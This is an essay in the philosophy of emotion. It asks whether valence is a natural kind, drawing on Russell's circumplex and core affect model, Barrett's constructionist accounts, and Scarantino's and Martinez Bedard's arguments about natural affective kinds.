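# Is Valence a Natural Kind? Core Affect, Subcortical Emotion Circuits and the Unity of Pleasure

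## What valence is and what would make it a natural kind

Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant character of a feeling. A warm bath and winning a game feel good, while a toothache and grief feel bad. Psychologists distinguish valence from arousal, which is how activated a person or animal is. Someone half asleep in a warm bath and someone shouting after a win both feel good, but the second is more aroused.

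Beyond feeling good, the bath and the win have little in common. The pleasure of the bath comes from heat on the skin and takes no thought. The pleasure of the win depends on knowing the rules and the score, and it would vanish if the referee reversed the result. People still use one word for both, and can usually tell which they enjoyed more. If all such states share one thing, a discovery about one pleasure has a good chance of holding for the others. Otherwise, "pleasant" is a convenient label for several different states, and what is true of the pleasure of eating may be false of the pleasure of music.

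### The word and its uses

*Appraising Valence* (Colombetti 2005) traces the word "valence" from the Latin *valentia*, "power" or "competence", through chemistry, where it is a positive whole number that bears on how an atom forms compounds, to the psychology of the 1930s. Edward Tolman used it in 1932 to translate the German psychologist Kurt Lewin's term *Aufforderungscharakter*, roughly "invitation character", meaning the pull or push that an object exerts on someone. Lewin's translators kept the word in 1935 because they wanted a neutral term for both attraction and repulsion, though they admitted to doing "a very little violence" to its older use. They also noted that an object gains or loses valence with the needs of the organism. In this usage, valence belonged to the food rather than to a hungry person's feeling about it.

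Psychologists only gradually applied the word "valence" to feelings. In the 1890s, Wilhelm Wundt treated pleasantness and unpleasantness as a basic dimension of feeling but did not call it valence. In Lewin's examples, whether an object's valence was positive or negative usually depended on the feeling it aroused, as with the child who wants to climb a tree and is afraid of it. Later psychologists renamed the pleasantness dimension "the valence dimension". James Russell, whose theory of core affect treats valence as one of two dimensions of an ever-present bodily feeling, did not use the word in 1980 but did by 1999.

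Meanwhile, other researchers used "valence" for other things. Colombetti counted more than half a dozen uses, and these do not always give the same episode the same valence.

| What has the valence | What "positive" means | A case where it parts from how the person feels |
|---|---|---|
| An object or event | It attracts | Picture sets class snakes as negative; a snake-keeper may enjoy the pictures |
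| Behaviour | Moving toward something | An angry person moves toward the target and feels bad |
| An evaluation | Judging something good | On one theory compassion is negative, because it judges a situation bad, however warm it feels |
| The relation to a goal | Reaching the goal | People feel jolly or anxious with no goal at stake |
| A facial expression | Raised corners of the mouth | People pose smiles |
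| A moral norm | A state one ought to have | A therapist may welcome anger in an abuse victim who had felt only guilt |

Confusing one row with another leads to bad inferences. The neuroscientist Richard Davidson presented evidence that approach depends on left prefrontal regions of the brain and withdrawal on right ones. Colombetti argues that he often went from this to claiming that positive emotions as such depend on the left hemisphere and feel good. Anger does not fit, since it involves approach but is unpleasant. Davidson himself admits that contentment does not fit either.

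From here on, "valence" means the pleasant or unpleasant character of a feeling, unless the sentence applies it to an object or a face. This report uses the word this way partly because Colombetti found that its other uses often depend on feeling. Explanations of why a picture or a behaviour counts as positive tend to come back to how it feels. Colombetti still thinks researchers would do better without the concept, because dividing feelings into two exclusive opposites is too crude.

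### Two accounts of a natural kind

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is structured, and not merely the interests of whoever does the grouping. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, the philosopher of science Paul Griffiths gives a working test by describing natural kinds as "categories about which we can make scientific discoveries". Findings about some members of a natural kind carry over to the rest. Round green things fail this test because they include, as the entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, and findings about the apples don't carry over to the tennis balls.

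Philosophers disagree about what makes this carrying-over possible. On the older account, each kind has an essence, a property that every member has and nothing else has. For gold, the usual example, that property is having 79 protons in the nucleus. Saul Kripke argued that a metal with the colour and shine of gold but another atomic number would not be gold. The number of protons also explains gold's other properties, because it fixes how many electrons a neutral atom has, and the electrons govern its chemistry. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample has therefore measured it for all of them. Kinds of this sort have sharp boundaries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out, chlorine has seventeen protons and argon eighteen, and no atom lies between them.

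If valence were like gold, all pleasant feelings would share some property that no other feeling has, and that property would explain what pleasant feelings do.

Few kinds in biology work this way, and the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account that fits them better. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. No single property is required for membership. Boyd's model case is the species. The members of a species share genes by interbreeding and face the same dangers, and these mechanisms keep most of them close to the norm. Very few people, for example, grow taller than 2.5 metres. Someone who does, perhaps because of a mutation or a faulty pituitary gland, is still human but is usually seriously ill and less likely to have children. The mechanism is stricter in species with a narrow way of life.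 The beard worm *Riftia pachyptila*, which lives at vents on the ocean floor, has no gut and feeds through bacteria in its body, so it needs every property that keeps those bacteria alive.

Carl Craver argues against Boyd that human convention partly determines where one mechanism stops and another begins, so the kinds are less independent of us than Boyd wanted. Matthew Slater would drop the mechanism from the definition and require only that the cluster be stable, whatever makes it so.

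This account sets a much easier test for pleasure. Pleasant feelings often come with approach, a wish to go on, a tendency to return to whatever caused them, and a judgement that it was good. Approach in anger or an unwelcome pleasure would be an exception of the kind found in every species. A cluster theorist must show that these things go together reliably and, on Boyd's version, that one mechanism or connected set of mechanisms is responsible.

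Jade is the standard example of a category that fails to be a natural kind. The word covers two minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium and magnesium) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium). Geologists need separate explanations of how each forms and separate predictions of where each will be found. Philosophers of language say that "jade" partially refers to each mineral. According to Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, its author, the philosopher Joseph LaPorte, argues that the Chinese word at first applied only to nephrite, and that people had worked the stone for thousands of years before they met the very similar jadeite. They could not have predicted from their long success with the word that they would later meet a second mineral.

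The category "jade" is still useful to a carver, because it supports fair guesses about how a stone will look and wear. Griffiths gives the example of domestic pets, a category that is no help to an anatomist but might be a good one for a theory of domestication. Whether a category is natural depends on which properties one wants to predict. "Pleasant feeling" might likewise be a good category for predicting what people will choose but a poor one for predicting what their brains are doing. Jade also poses some difficulty for Slater's looser definition, since its surface properties cluster stably enough even though two different structures produce them.

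### Emotion as a test case

Philosophers have also debated the related question of whether emotion is a natural kind, and Griffiths argued that it is not. His main evidence is a contrast between two sorts of episode. In one, someone pokes a man in the back as he queues outside a nightclub, and he spins round with a threatening face, ready to fight, before he has had time to think. Psychologists call this quick, automatic reaction an affect program. It occurs in all human cultures and relies on old brain structures that people share with many other vertebrates. In the other, a person reflects on a failing marriage and feels a deep guilt that can last through months of negotiation and shape long-term plans.

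Griffiths holds that each sort of emotion has its own explanation, even where everyday language gives two sorts one name, as it does with sudden fright and considered fear. Both deal with danger, but in biology a shared function is a poor guide to shared mechanisms. Bat wings and bird wings both produce lift, yet their internal structures are very different. Shared ancestry is a much better guide, which is why neuroscientists can learn about human fear from rats but would be rash to extrapolate to octopuses.

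One can accept all this and still define "emotion". "Superlunary" has a clear definition, "outside the orbit of the moon", but nobody since Galileo has thought that superlunary objects form a natural kind. Vitamins are a closer parallel. They are a varied group of chemicals that humans need and mostly cannot make for themselves, and they have no common nature to investigate.

The main reply is that complex emotions are elaborations of simple ones, so all emotions share a common process. The philosopher Louis Charland drew on neuroscience to argue for a version of this view, in which all emotions share a core process that generates affect, the general term for states that feel good or bad. Griffiths answers that such a process, if it exists, is also involved in hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure. The category it defines is then much larger than emotion, and grouping all its members together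 would be like a chemistry that classed alloys, compounds and pure elements simply as "chemical substances".

That answer may be right about emotion, but it doesn't rule out valence as a natural kind. Charland (2005), in *The heat of emotion*, complained that the debate over natural kinds had ignored valence entirely, although it is probably the best mark for telling emotion from cognition. Researchers widely agree that valence is at least the defining mark of affective states, and the entry on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as what unites emotions, moods and other such states. But an agreed defining mark doesn't make a group a natural kind, since superlunary objects (those beyond the moon's orbit) had one too and are not a natural kind. Many researchers use "affect" as others use "memory", as a cover term for functions that may work in quite different ways.

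### Three questions of unity

Asking whether valence is one thing involves at least three questions. Do all pleasures share one property? Do pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale? If there is a shared property, is it felt, functional or neural?

Philosophers have long doubted that all pleasures share a property. Aristotle held that there are as many pleasures as there are pleasant activities. Anthony Kenny argued in 1963 that pleasure is not an extra feeling that one could add to an activity or take away from it; the enjoyment of a friend's company cannot be separated from the company. These observations weigh more against pleasure as a separable ingredient of experiences than against pleasure as a dimension they share. Loudness, for example, cannot be separated from a song, yet two otherwise very different songs can be equally loud.

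If valence is a single scale, more pleasure just is less displeasure, as warmer is less cold. Mixed feelings are the hard cases for this view. Plato's example was scratching an itch, and others are nostalgia and hearing that a close friend got the job you wanted. Magda Arnold explained such cases as rapid switches of attention between the pleasant and the unpleasant. Colombetti suggests that some may be more like a sweet-and-sour dish, where you can't attend to one taste without the other. If she is right, two scales describe those cases better than one. David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed such a model in 1985, in which positive and negative affect are independent dimensions that can both be high at once. Introspection alone is unlikely to settle whether mixed feelings alternate or blend, since a fast enough alternation might be hard to tell from a blend.

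A property shared by all pleasant states could be a quality of the experience, something the states do, or a brain process behind them. Jesse Prinz, for instance, takes positive emotions to be the ones we want to sustain. Pleasant states might all have this effect without feeling alike. Colombetti doubts even the functional claim as it stands, since we do not want every pleasure to go on for long. Charland holds that the pleasantness of an experience depends partly on how the person attends to it, so there may be no fixed felt quality before they do.

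The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose every pleasure depends on one brain signal, every displeasure depends on another, and neither signal suppresses the other. Pleasures would then share a property, but pleasure and displeasure would still run on separate systems, so scratching an itch could raise both. Or suppose each pleasure has its own opposite, with drinking opposed to thirst and company to loneliness, and drinking and company have nothing in common. Robert Solomon and Lori Stone came close to this view when they wrote that "there are many such polarities and contrasts". Researchers who agree that pleasures share a property and that one scale holds them all could still disagree about whether that property is a feel or a role. The only dependence among the questions is that this last one arises only if pleasures do share a property.

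All three bear on hedonism, the view that pleasure alone is good in itself for someone and displeasure alone is bad. Much of the view's appeal comes from seeming to name one thing. If "pleasure" covers several, the hedonist must either pick one or accept that several different things are good and explain why friendship and knowledge are not also among them. The scale matters because hedonists want to weigh pleasure against displeasure. If these are separate quantities, it is not obvious that any fact about the feelings settles how pleasant a warm bath must be to make up for a toothache. And if what pleasures share is a function, such as keeping a person at an activity, then the good would lie in what the state does, which is probably not what most people drawn to hedonism had in mind.

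## Russell's and Barrett's core affect accounts

The psychologists James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett developed the best-known form of psychological construction, the view that emotions such as fear are assembled from more general ingredients and don't each have a dedicated brain circuit. For Russell, and for many years for Barrett, the main ingredient was a feeling that everyone has all the time and that varies in how pleasant and how activated it is. On this view, the warm bath and the win can be equally pleasant in exactly the same sense, but they differ in how aroused the person is and in what the feeling is about.

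### The circle of feeling words

Before 1980, most psychologists who measured mood by questionnaire treated sadness, anxiety, anger and elation as separate dimensions, usually six to twelve in all. Taken literally, this meant that you could not predict how elated someone was from how sad they were. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed that two dimensions are enough. He arranged feelings like points on a compass, with pleasure in the east, displeasure in the west, arousal in the north and sleepiness in the south. Excitement is in the north-east because it is pleasant and aroused, and its opposite, depression, is in the south-west. Distress is in the north-west and contentment in the south-east. A circumplex is a set of variables that fall in a circular order, with similar ones side by side and opposites facing each other.

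For the first test, Russell gave 36 students at the University of British Columbia eight words for feelings and asked them to arrange the words around a circle by similarity and opposition. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted, regardless of starting point or direction. Guessing would almost never produce that order, since there are 2,520 possible ones. The same students had already sorted 28 words into eight categories named after those feelings, and few words fitted only one category. For "happy", 21 students chose pleasure, 8 excitement, 5 contentment and 2 arousal. Russell suggested that this overlap may explain the circle, since each word shades into its neighbours and leaves no gaps.

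Because Russell had supplied both the categories and the circle, this test could not show that people would arrange feelings this way unprompted. In a second test, which imposed less structure, another 34 students who had never taken a psychology course sorted the 28 words into groups of similar feelings, making 4 groups, then 7, 10 and 13. Russell scored each pair of words by how often the students grouped them together, then used a multidimensional scaling program to map the words, with similar ones close together. The map's "stress", which measures how badly it fits the scores and is zero for a perfect fit, was .288 with one dimension and .073 with two. A third dimension lowered it only to .053, and Russell could not readily interpret any dimension after the second. The two-dimensional map again had pleasure along one axis and arousal along the other. When he plotted the words by ratings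 of their pleasantness and arousal, the result nearly matched both earlier maps.

All this concerns what people take feeling words to mean. To find out how people feel, Russell asked 343 students how accurately each of 518 adjectives described their feelings so far that day. He then ran a principal-components analysis on the ratings of his 28 words, using synonyms for two that were not on the list. This method finds a few scores that reproduce much of the variation in people's answers. If students who rate "happy" high also tend to rate "delighted" high and "sad" low, one score can stand in for all three words. Two components accounted for 45.8 per cent of the variation, and the words again formed a rough circle. The next three components added only 13.1 per cent.

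More than half of the variation in what people reported lies outside the two main components. Russell attributed some of this to error, since answers to single questions are unreliable, and some to differences in how people use rating scales. Some of it may reflect real differences in feeling, though, and the circle is better evidence that pleasure and arousal are major dimensions of feeling than that they are the only ones.

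### Which axes, and whether pleasure opposes displeasure

These statistics do not show that pleasantness is a basic dimension. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new ones, from excitement to depression and from distress to contentment, that locate every word just as well. Russell accepted this and called the two descriptions complementary. The claim that valence is more fundamental than excitement therefore needs a further argument. Working together in the late 1990s, Russell and Barrett argued that each rotated axis mixes two separate things, how good a state feels and how activated it is.

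The rotation also explains much of the apparent conflict with Watson and Tellegen's model of two independent dimensions. Their "positive affect" and "negative affect" are both highly activated, but the first is pleasant and the second unpleasant. On the circle they lie about 90 degrees apart, so they should be nearly uncorrelated even if pleasure and displeasure are perfect opposites. Watson and Tellegen later renamed them positive and negative activation.

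Russell, Barrett and their colleagues also asked people about current feelings that are true opposites, such as happy and sad, and estimated what the correlations would be without measurement error. These ranged from −.84 to −.93, where −1 would mean that more of one always goes with proportionately less of the other. This is good evidence that a single scale describes most feelings most of the time. But correlations across many reports could be this strong even if people occasionally felt happy and sad together.

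### Core affect

The circle describes how feelings relate to one another but not what they are. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, proposed that feelings are based on core affect, a state of the nervous system that people can experience as "simply feeling good or bad, energized or enervated". At any moment, core affect is a single blend of pleasure and arousal, which one point in the circle can represent.

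Russell compares core affect to felt body temperature. You can notice how warm you are whenever you like, and you would feel warm or cold even if you had no words for it and no idea of the cause. The feeling has no smaller psychological parts, so analysing it further leads to biology. Russell says a person likewise always has some core affect. It fills consciousness when it is strong or changing rapidly, stays in the background when it is mild, and may drop out of awareness when it is neutral and steady.

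Core affect also doesn't need an object. Fear of a bear is about the bear, but someone can wake up feeling low about nothing in particular. Russell cites an experiment by Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julie Wilbarger in which people's core affect changed in response to stimuli they did not consciously perceive. In some circumstances the change appeared as a mood, and in others as liking for a drink. Many other things change core affect without our noticing, including hormones, the time of day, background noise and the immune system's response to infection. People cannot observe these causes directly, so they infer them, sometimes wrongly.

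Russell separates core affect from the perception of affective quality, which is the perception of a thing as pleasant, upsetting or boring. A depressed patient may see that a sunset is beautiful and feel no better. This distinction helps with mixed feelings, which are a problem for any single scale from pleasant to unpleasant. If you are always at one point on the map, your core affect cannot be both pleasant and unpleasant when you hear that a close friend got the job you wanted. Russell could say that you feel bad while perceiving the news as good. That is plausible for the friend's job, but less so for scratching an itch, where you seem to feel both the pleasure and the discomfort.

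Russell places core affect at the centre of every emotionally charged event. Pride, for instance, is feeling good about oneself, where "feeling good" is the core affect and "about oneself" is a thought added to it. But he also says in the same paper that an episode counts as an emotion by resembling a typical case, and that no single component is necessary. These claims are consistent only if "every" allows for some atypical exceptions.

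Russell needed more than core affect to distinguish emotions from one another. Anger, fear, jealousy, disgust and guilt are all unpleasant and activated, and he accepts that they might all occur with identical core affect. By his own account, his 1980 model failed to explain how they differ.

### From a bear to "I am afraid"

Russell illustrates how the rest of an emotion comes about with the example of Alice, who is strolling calmly through the woods when a bear steps into her path. She perceives the bear as upsetting. Her core affect swings from calm to unpleasant and highly aroused, possibly before she consciously sees the bear. She then attributes the change to the bear, which makes the bear the object of her feeling. Meanwhile she keeps assessing the bear, what it may do and what that means for her. Her bad feeling makes bad possibilities come to mind more easily.

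Alice's displeasure reflects how serious the problem is and her arousal prepares her for effort, but neither determines that she will run. She chooses to run in light of the situation. Other fears lead her to very different actions, such as speeding toward the airport when she is afraid of missing a flight, or buying bonds when she is afraid of a fall in stock prices. Her face and heartbeat change, partly because of her core affect and partly because she is about to run. Finally, she may notice that she is afraid, which Russell calls emotional meta-experience. She compares what is happening to her with a mental script for fear and finds that it fits.

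These processes overlap, their order can vary, and none of them is the fear itself. On Russell's view, the racing heart and the running each have their own explanation, and "fear" is the name an observer, who may be Alice herself, gives to the whole pattern, whereas on the traditional view the bear causes fear, which causes the racing heart and the running. Russell compares emotions to constellations such as the Big Dipper, whose stars are real but form a dipper only from our position.

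Russell draws two testable predictions from this. The first is that no brain circuit or chemical should be unique to fear, which contradicts Jaak Panksepp's theory of inherited emotion systems. The second is that the parts of an emotion should often occur without one another, since no common cause produces them all. In his example, when Alice watches *Aliens*, her core affect really changes and her muscles tense, but she does not run out of the theatre.

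### Barrett's conceptual act

Barrett agrees with Russell that fear and anger are not basic units of the mind. *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* describes a driver who yells and shakes a fist, a person who sits quietly seething in a boardroom and a child who stomps or throws a toy, all of whom we call angry. On the view Barrett opposes, a single brain mechanism causes every case of anger. She argues that the evidence is inconsistent with boundaries between emotions in the brain or body. She therefore disagrees with Griffiths, who thinks that affect programs do mark out some kinds of emotion.

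Barrett's main addition was to give concepts a larger role. According to the conceptual act theory, which she introduced in 2006, the mind turns affect into an emotion by categorising it with a concept suited to the situation. Suppose Alice is in an unpleasant, highly aroused state. She puts together a concept of fear for this situation from past experience, including how her body felt then. When she applies the concept to her present state, she has an instance of fear. If she were in the same state during a quarrel, she might apply a different concept and be angry.

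Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, illustrate this flexibility with a dandelion, which may be food in a salad, a weed in a garden or a flower in a bouquet, depending on a person's goals. Because people learn many of their emotion concepts from others, the theory combines psychological construction with social construction, the view that emotions come from cultural elements such as roles, beliefs and values.

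In Russell's account, Alice also categorises her state, but this categorisation comes late and changes little, because she could run from the bear without ever noticing that she was afraid. In Barrett's account, categorisation is part of what produces the emotion, so without it Alice has affect but no fear.

Critics have taken this to mean that emotions are illusions. Barrett (2015), in *Ten common misconceptions about Psychological construction Theories of emotion*, admits that she and Russell helped to cause this misunderstanding by using visual illusions as analogies. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Barrett's point was that what people see depends on past experience as well as on what reaches the eye. Accurate perception also depends on past experience, so this dependence does not make emotions illusions.

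Barrett also finds more variety within each emotion than some other constructionists do. Andrew Ortony and Gerald Clore hold that instances of fear differ physically but have the same psychological meaning. Barrett thinks the meaning varies too.

### The predictive account

In the conceptual act theory as first presented, a feeling arises and a concept then gives it meaning. By 2015 Barrett was describing this process in terms of prediction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain continually uses past experience to predict incoming signals, mostly unconsciously, and corrects its predictions against the signals that arrive. Barrett applied this idea to interoception, the brain's sensing and modelling of the state of the body.

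On this account, when Alice sees the bear, her brain uses past experience to predict the signals her body is about to send, so the concept of fear no longer comes after the racing heart. Her brain then compares the prediction with the signals that arrive. If they differ, it can either revise the prediction or change the signals by moving the body or shifting attention. The instance of fear is the whole series of brain states, including what past experience contributed. If the bear turns out to be a fallen tree, her brain revises the prediction and the fear presumably ends.

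To support her theory, Barrett cites anatomical work that found ten connections from the cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, for every one that carries sensory signals from the thalamus to the cortex. Signals from the cortex therefore have ample routes by which to shape sensation, but the theory needs separate evidence that they carry predictions and that feelings arise this way.

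The move to prediction eventually changed Barrett's view of valence. Barrett and Lida start from the brain's need to supply the body with energy, which it does best by anticipating the body's needs, a process called allostasis. While doing so, the brain gives meaning to signals from inside and outside the body, and the features of experience emerge from this process. Barrett and Lida write that emotions "do not arise from categorizing affect". In their account, valence and arousal are abstract features that the brain computes while making sense of its signals, rather than raw material to which concepts are applied.

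They call a feature abstract when the things that share it may have little in common physically. Grasshoppers are food in some situations and pests in others, and the insect's own properties don't determine which. Valence seems to be similar. Flu, hunger and nerves before an exam put the body in very different states, but they may be equally unpleasant. Valence would then be a low-detail summary of how the body is doing as the brain regulates it. Calling valence a computed feature doesn't explain which computation produces it, or why some results feel good and others bad. Theories that identify valence with prediction error or free energy try to answer these questions.

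### What each account takes valence to be

Both authors changed their minds, and in roughly opposite directions.

| Account | What valence is | Where it stands in an emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Russell in 1980 | One axis of the mental structure people use to interpret feelings, including their own | A result of interpretation |
| Russell in 2003 | One dimension of a neurophysiological state, felt as something simple | Present before interpretation |
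| Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) | Part of core affect, a psychologically irreducible property of the mind | An ingredient |
| Barrett and Lida | An abstract feature that the brain computes | A feature of the finished experience |

In 1980 Russell held that people become aware of a feeling only after they have unconsciously interpreted it, so that "affective experience itself is the end product of a cognitive process". In 2003 he described core affect as a feeling that needs no interpretation. Barrett began near this second position. In 2006 she called valence a basic building block of emotional life, and in 2009 she and Eliza Bliss-Moreau called affect fundamental. Her later view is closer to Russell's first one, because both treat pleasantness as a result of interpretation. But Russell thought this interpretation relied on a structure of concepts for feelings, while Barrett attributes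 it to a general process that also produces memories, perceptions and actions.

In 2003 Russell answered the three questions of unity by holding that all pleasures share a property, that pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale, and that the shared property is both felt and neural, since he regards the feeling and the brain state as two aspects of the same thing. He left it to biologists to identify the brain state. On Barrett's later view, pleasant experiences still have something in common, but it need not be one physical state that recurs in each. That makes it harder to say whether core affect is a natural kind.

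### Whether the axes come from the words

A common objection is that the two axes reflect how psychologists ask their questions. Russell's 28 words include "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy", which guarantee a low-arousal end, but not "proud", "ashamed", "loving" or "disgusted". A different list might have produced other dimensions. Russell himself began with three. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), he recalled working in 1970 on studies of how surroundings affect people. That work led to a model with pleasure, arousal and dominance, where dominance runs from feeling in control to feeling controlled.

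Russell later concluded that dominance accounts for little of the variation and describes the causes and consequences of a feeling more than the feeling itself. He and Barrett say much the same about other additional dimensions. This is reasonable if one already accepts that being in control is a belief about one's situation. But someone who thinks that feeling powerful is itself a way of feeling could say that Russell has excluded dominance by definition.

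The rating method matters too, as Russell had argued against his opponents. Ray Meddis had shown in 1972 that changing the answer format of mood questionnaires turned many one-ended scales into a few two-ended ones. Russell also corrected for some people's tendency to agree with any description by rescaling the ratings so that all 343 students had the same average and spread across the 518 adjectives. The correction is sensible, but it assumes that a high average comes from a habit of answering. A student who really felt both very happy and very sad that day would also have had a high average, and the correction would have removed part of the evidence that they felt both.

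The deeper version of the objection is that the axes describe only our concepts, not feelings. The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade had similarly claimed that the results of personality questionnaires mostly reflect how raters think. Russell replied in 1980 that concepts and feelings cannot be separated in this way, because people use the same mental structure to interpret their own states and to judge what words mean. This explains why word ratings and mood reports gave such similar circles. But Russell thereby accepts much of the objection, since the circle might then reflect our concepts as much as whatever they interpret.

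In his later reply, Russell treats words like thermometer readings, as a way of finding out about a feeling that exists without them, just as felt temperature does. He therefore points to evidence that doesn't depend on words. For example, the strength of the startle reflex varies with whether the pictures people see or the recorded sounds they hear are pleasant or unpleasant, which suggests a general mechanism based on valence. Barrett doesn't need to treat words this way, because on her account concepts help to make the experience, so one would expect the two to match.

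Russell's non-verbal evidence is an important addition, but it is not fully independent of self-report. He accepts that researchers must at first check such measures against what people report. If they count a reflex as a measure of valence because it varies with people's ratings of pleasantness, its agreement with those ratings cannot be strong evidence that the ratings measure something real.

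## Whether constructionists can treat core affect as a natural kind

In 2006 Barrett denied that anger, fear and sadness are natural kinds and proposed that psychologists study core affect instead. She called the case that core affect is a natural kind "suggestive", while admitting that nobody had yet done the critical experiments. Her two claims about natural kinds are hard to reconcile. If the mind builds emotions out of core affect, constructionists need core affect to be something real. Valence is one of core affect's two dimensions, so its standing is at stake too.

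### The two claims

Barrett used two tests for a natural kind. The first requires every instance to share a set of properties that occur together, so that all cases of anger would have a characteristic face, pattern of heart activity and action. The second requires a single underlying cause that makes the instances what they are, whatever they look like. She judged that emotions had so far failed both. People's ratings of their sadness, fear and other unpleasant emotions correlate so strongly that a score for one often adds nothing to the others. Behaviour also varies with how close a threat is. A rat orients toward a distant threat, freezes when the threat is closer, and fights or runs when an attack is imminent.

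For core affect, she pointed to several measures that seemed to agree, including self-reports, facial muscle activity, voice, bodily reactions and brain activity. She took them to support a general affect system, possibly present at birth and shared with other mammals. She described core affect as a barometer, with feelings as its readings of how a person stands in relation to their surroundings.

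Barrett expected some psychologists to object that the natural-kind standard is too high for their field. She answered that many influential theories assume emotions meet it, so it is fair to check whether they do. But then it is also fair to apply the standard to core affect.

### Scarantino's argument

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino held her to this. Scarantino (2009), in *Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds*, argues as follows.

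1. "Natural kind" has two readings. The essence reading requires defining properties that all members share. The mechanism reading is Boyd's homeostatic property cluster account, which requires no such property.
2. Episodes of anger vary so much in feeling, bodily reaction and behaviour that no single property is necessary for being angry. The same goes for fear and the rest. On the essence reading, emotions are therefore not natural kinds.
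3. The essence reading doesn't suit psychology or biology, where members of a kind normally vary.
4. On the mechanism reading, variety proves much less. The same mechanism could produce a fixed stare and bared teeth in one situation and silent stillness in a long marital quarrel.
5. The everyday category of fear still fails the mechanism test, because its instances share no cluster of properties that is useful to psychology. What researchers learn about fear as an affect program may tell them nothing about an unconscious fear of failing. But a narrower category, such as affect-program fear, could still be a natural kind.
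6. Core affect is more varied than any single emotion. Because it is always present, the category contains every case of rage, fear and joy, as well as fatigue, sleep, serenity and concentration.
7. All these states have some degree of valence and some degree of arousal, but nothing of interest to psychologists follows from that alone. Findings about the core affect in fear will shed no light on the core affect in fatigue.
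8. Neither everyday emotions nor core affect are natural kinds, and core affect is the less likely candidate. Researchers should split both into narrower categories and test those.

Barrett had already granted that an emotion could have a mechanism even if its signs vary. She wrote that an anger mechanism would mark an episode as anger even if something, such as an effort at self-control, disrupted the usual signs. Scarantino notes that, if so, the absence of a common pattern cannot show that there is no such mechanism. But its absence doesn't show that there is one either. A hidden mechanism whose effects differ every time is very hard to test for, and Barrett later complained that theories of this sort are almost impossible to falsify.

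Scarantino's inference from anger to core affect is weaker. He treats core affect as a worse candidate for a natural kind than anger because it contains all the emotions and much more. But a wide category can be natural when a narrower one inside it is not. Zoologists have learned a great deal about animals in general, though animals are a wider and more varied group than Griffiths's domestic pets. Scarantino's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that no interesting generalizations hold across core affect, and his only support for that claim is a comparison of fear with fatigue. Russell's point that people can misjudge what caused their core affect may be a counterexample, since it should apply as much to someone irritable from lack of sleep as to someone on edge after a near miss on the road.

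### Positive valence by itself

Scarantino considers a reply on Barrett's behalf, that feelings, bodies and brains may differ more clearly between positive and negative emotions than between, say, fear and anger. He cites a review that found this for bodily reactions. He takes no position on whether it holds generally, because he thinks it would not make core affect a natural kind. At best, it would show that "positive emotion" and "negative emotion" are two natural kinds, and core affect would still be a mixture of them.

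This concession matters more for the unity of pleasure than Scarantino's main conclusion does, because the whole space of core affect could be too mixed to be a kind even if its pleasant half were one. That half also includes more than "positive emotion", which covers joy and pride but probably not the pleasure of a warm bath. So even if positive emotions were a natural kind, the pleasure of the bath might not belong to it. Scarantino does not ask whether findings about that pleasure would also apply to the pleasure of the win.

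A year earlier, his student Brandie Martinez Bedard had concluded in her master's thesis, *Is Core Affect a Natural Kind?* (2008), that valence as a whole is not a natural kind but that positive and negative valence may each be one. She cited evidence that pleasant states go with activity in the cheek muscle that produces a smile, and unpleasant ones with activity in the brow muscle that produces a frown, in infants as well as adults. People also blink less in response to pleasant pictures and more in response to unpleasant ones, and nuns who used more positive words in their diaries lived longer. She split arousal into high and low in the same way, which gave her four candidate kinds, one for each quarter of Russell's circle.

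Most of this evidence comes from comparing extremes, but we need to know what happens in between to distinguish two kinds from one scale. Someone who studied only very hot and very cold water would also find two contrasting sets of properties, and might conclude that hot and cold water were separate kinds. Martinez Bedard does report what happens in between for arousal. The sweat glands become steadily more active as people rate pictures as more arousing, whether the pictures are pleasant or not. She takes this as support for two kinds, but a steady rise looks much more like a single quantity.

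Smiling and frowning use different facial muscles, which is better evidence for a split, but one quantity can drive two separate responses. A thermostat that measures only temperature may turn on the heating below one temperature and the cooling above another.

Her four quarters have even less support. In her summary, every property of a quarter comes from its valence or its arousal, and none comes from the combination of the two. We would expect the same result if valence and arousal were independent dimensions and the quarters were not kinds.

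Boyd's account also requires a mechanism that holds the cluster together, and for this Martinez Bedard relied mainly on studies that linked pleasant feelings to the left side of the brain and unpleasant ones to the right. The review she quotes links the left side to emotions that involve approach, and she inserts "positive valence" as an equivalent. Colombetti had criticised the same step in Davidson's work, and anger, which is unpleasant but involves approach, is again a counterexample. Martinez Bedard calls her evidence on mechanisms extremely general. This leaves a cluster of things that often accompany pleasant states, mostly measured while people looked at pictures, with no known mechanism behind it.

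### Temperature and the standard for a dimension

Scarantino and Martinez Bedard both treat core affect as a category whose members must resemble one another. But Russell and Barrett describe it with two dimensions, and deciding whether a dimension is a natural kind may require a different test.

Temperature is a useful comparison for core affect. Stars, soup and concrete all have a temperature, but little else follows from their having one. Scarantino's reasoning correctly implies that "things that have a temperature" is not a natural kind. Physicists have never needed it to be one, because they can use the value of the temperature to predict how heat will flow. When two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, whatever they are made of, and if their temperatures are equal there is no net flow. Temperature also doesn't need the same physical basis everywhere. In a simple gas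 it reflects how fast the molecules move, and in a solid it reflects how strongly the atoms vibrate.

Core affect is the same odd sort of category, since it contains every possible combination of two values. Scarantino's argument against it would therefore also work against the set of all readings on any scale. The argument shows that Barrett chose the wrong term in 2006, but not that valence is unreal. Her barometer comparison fits a quantity better than a kind, because we ask whether a barometer tracks something and whether that helps predict the weather, not whether all its readings form a natural kind.

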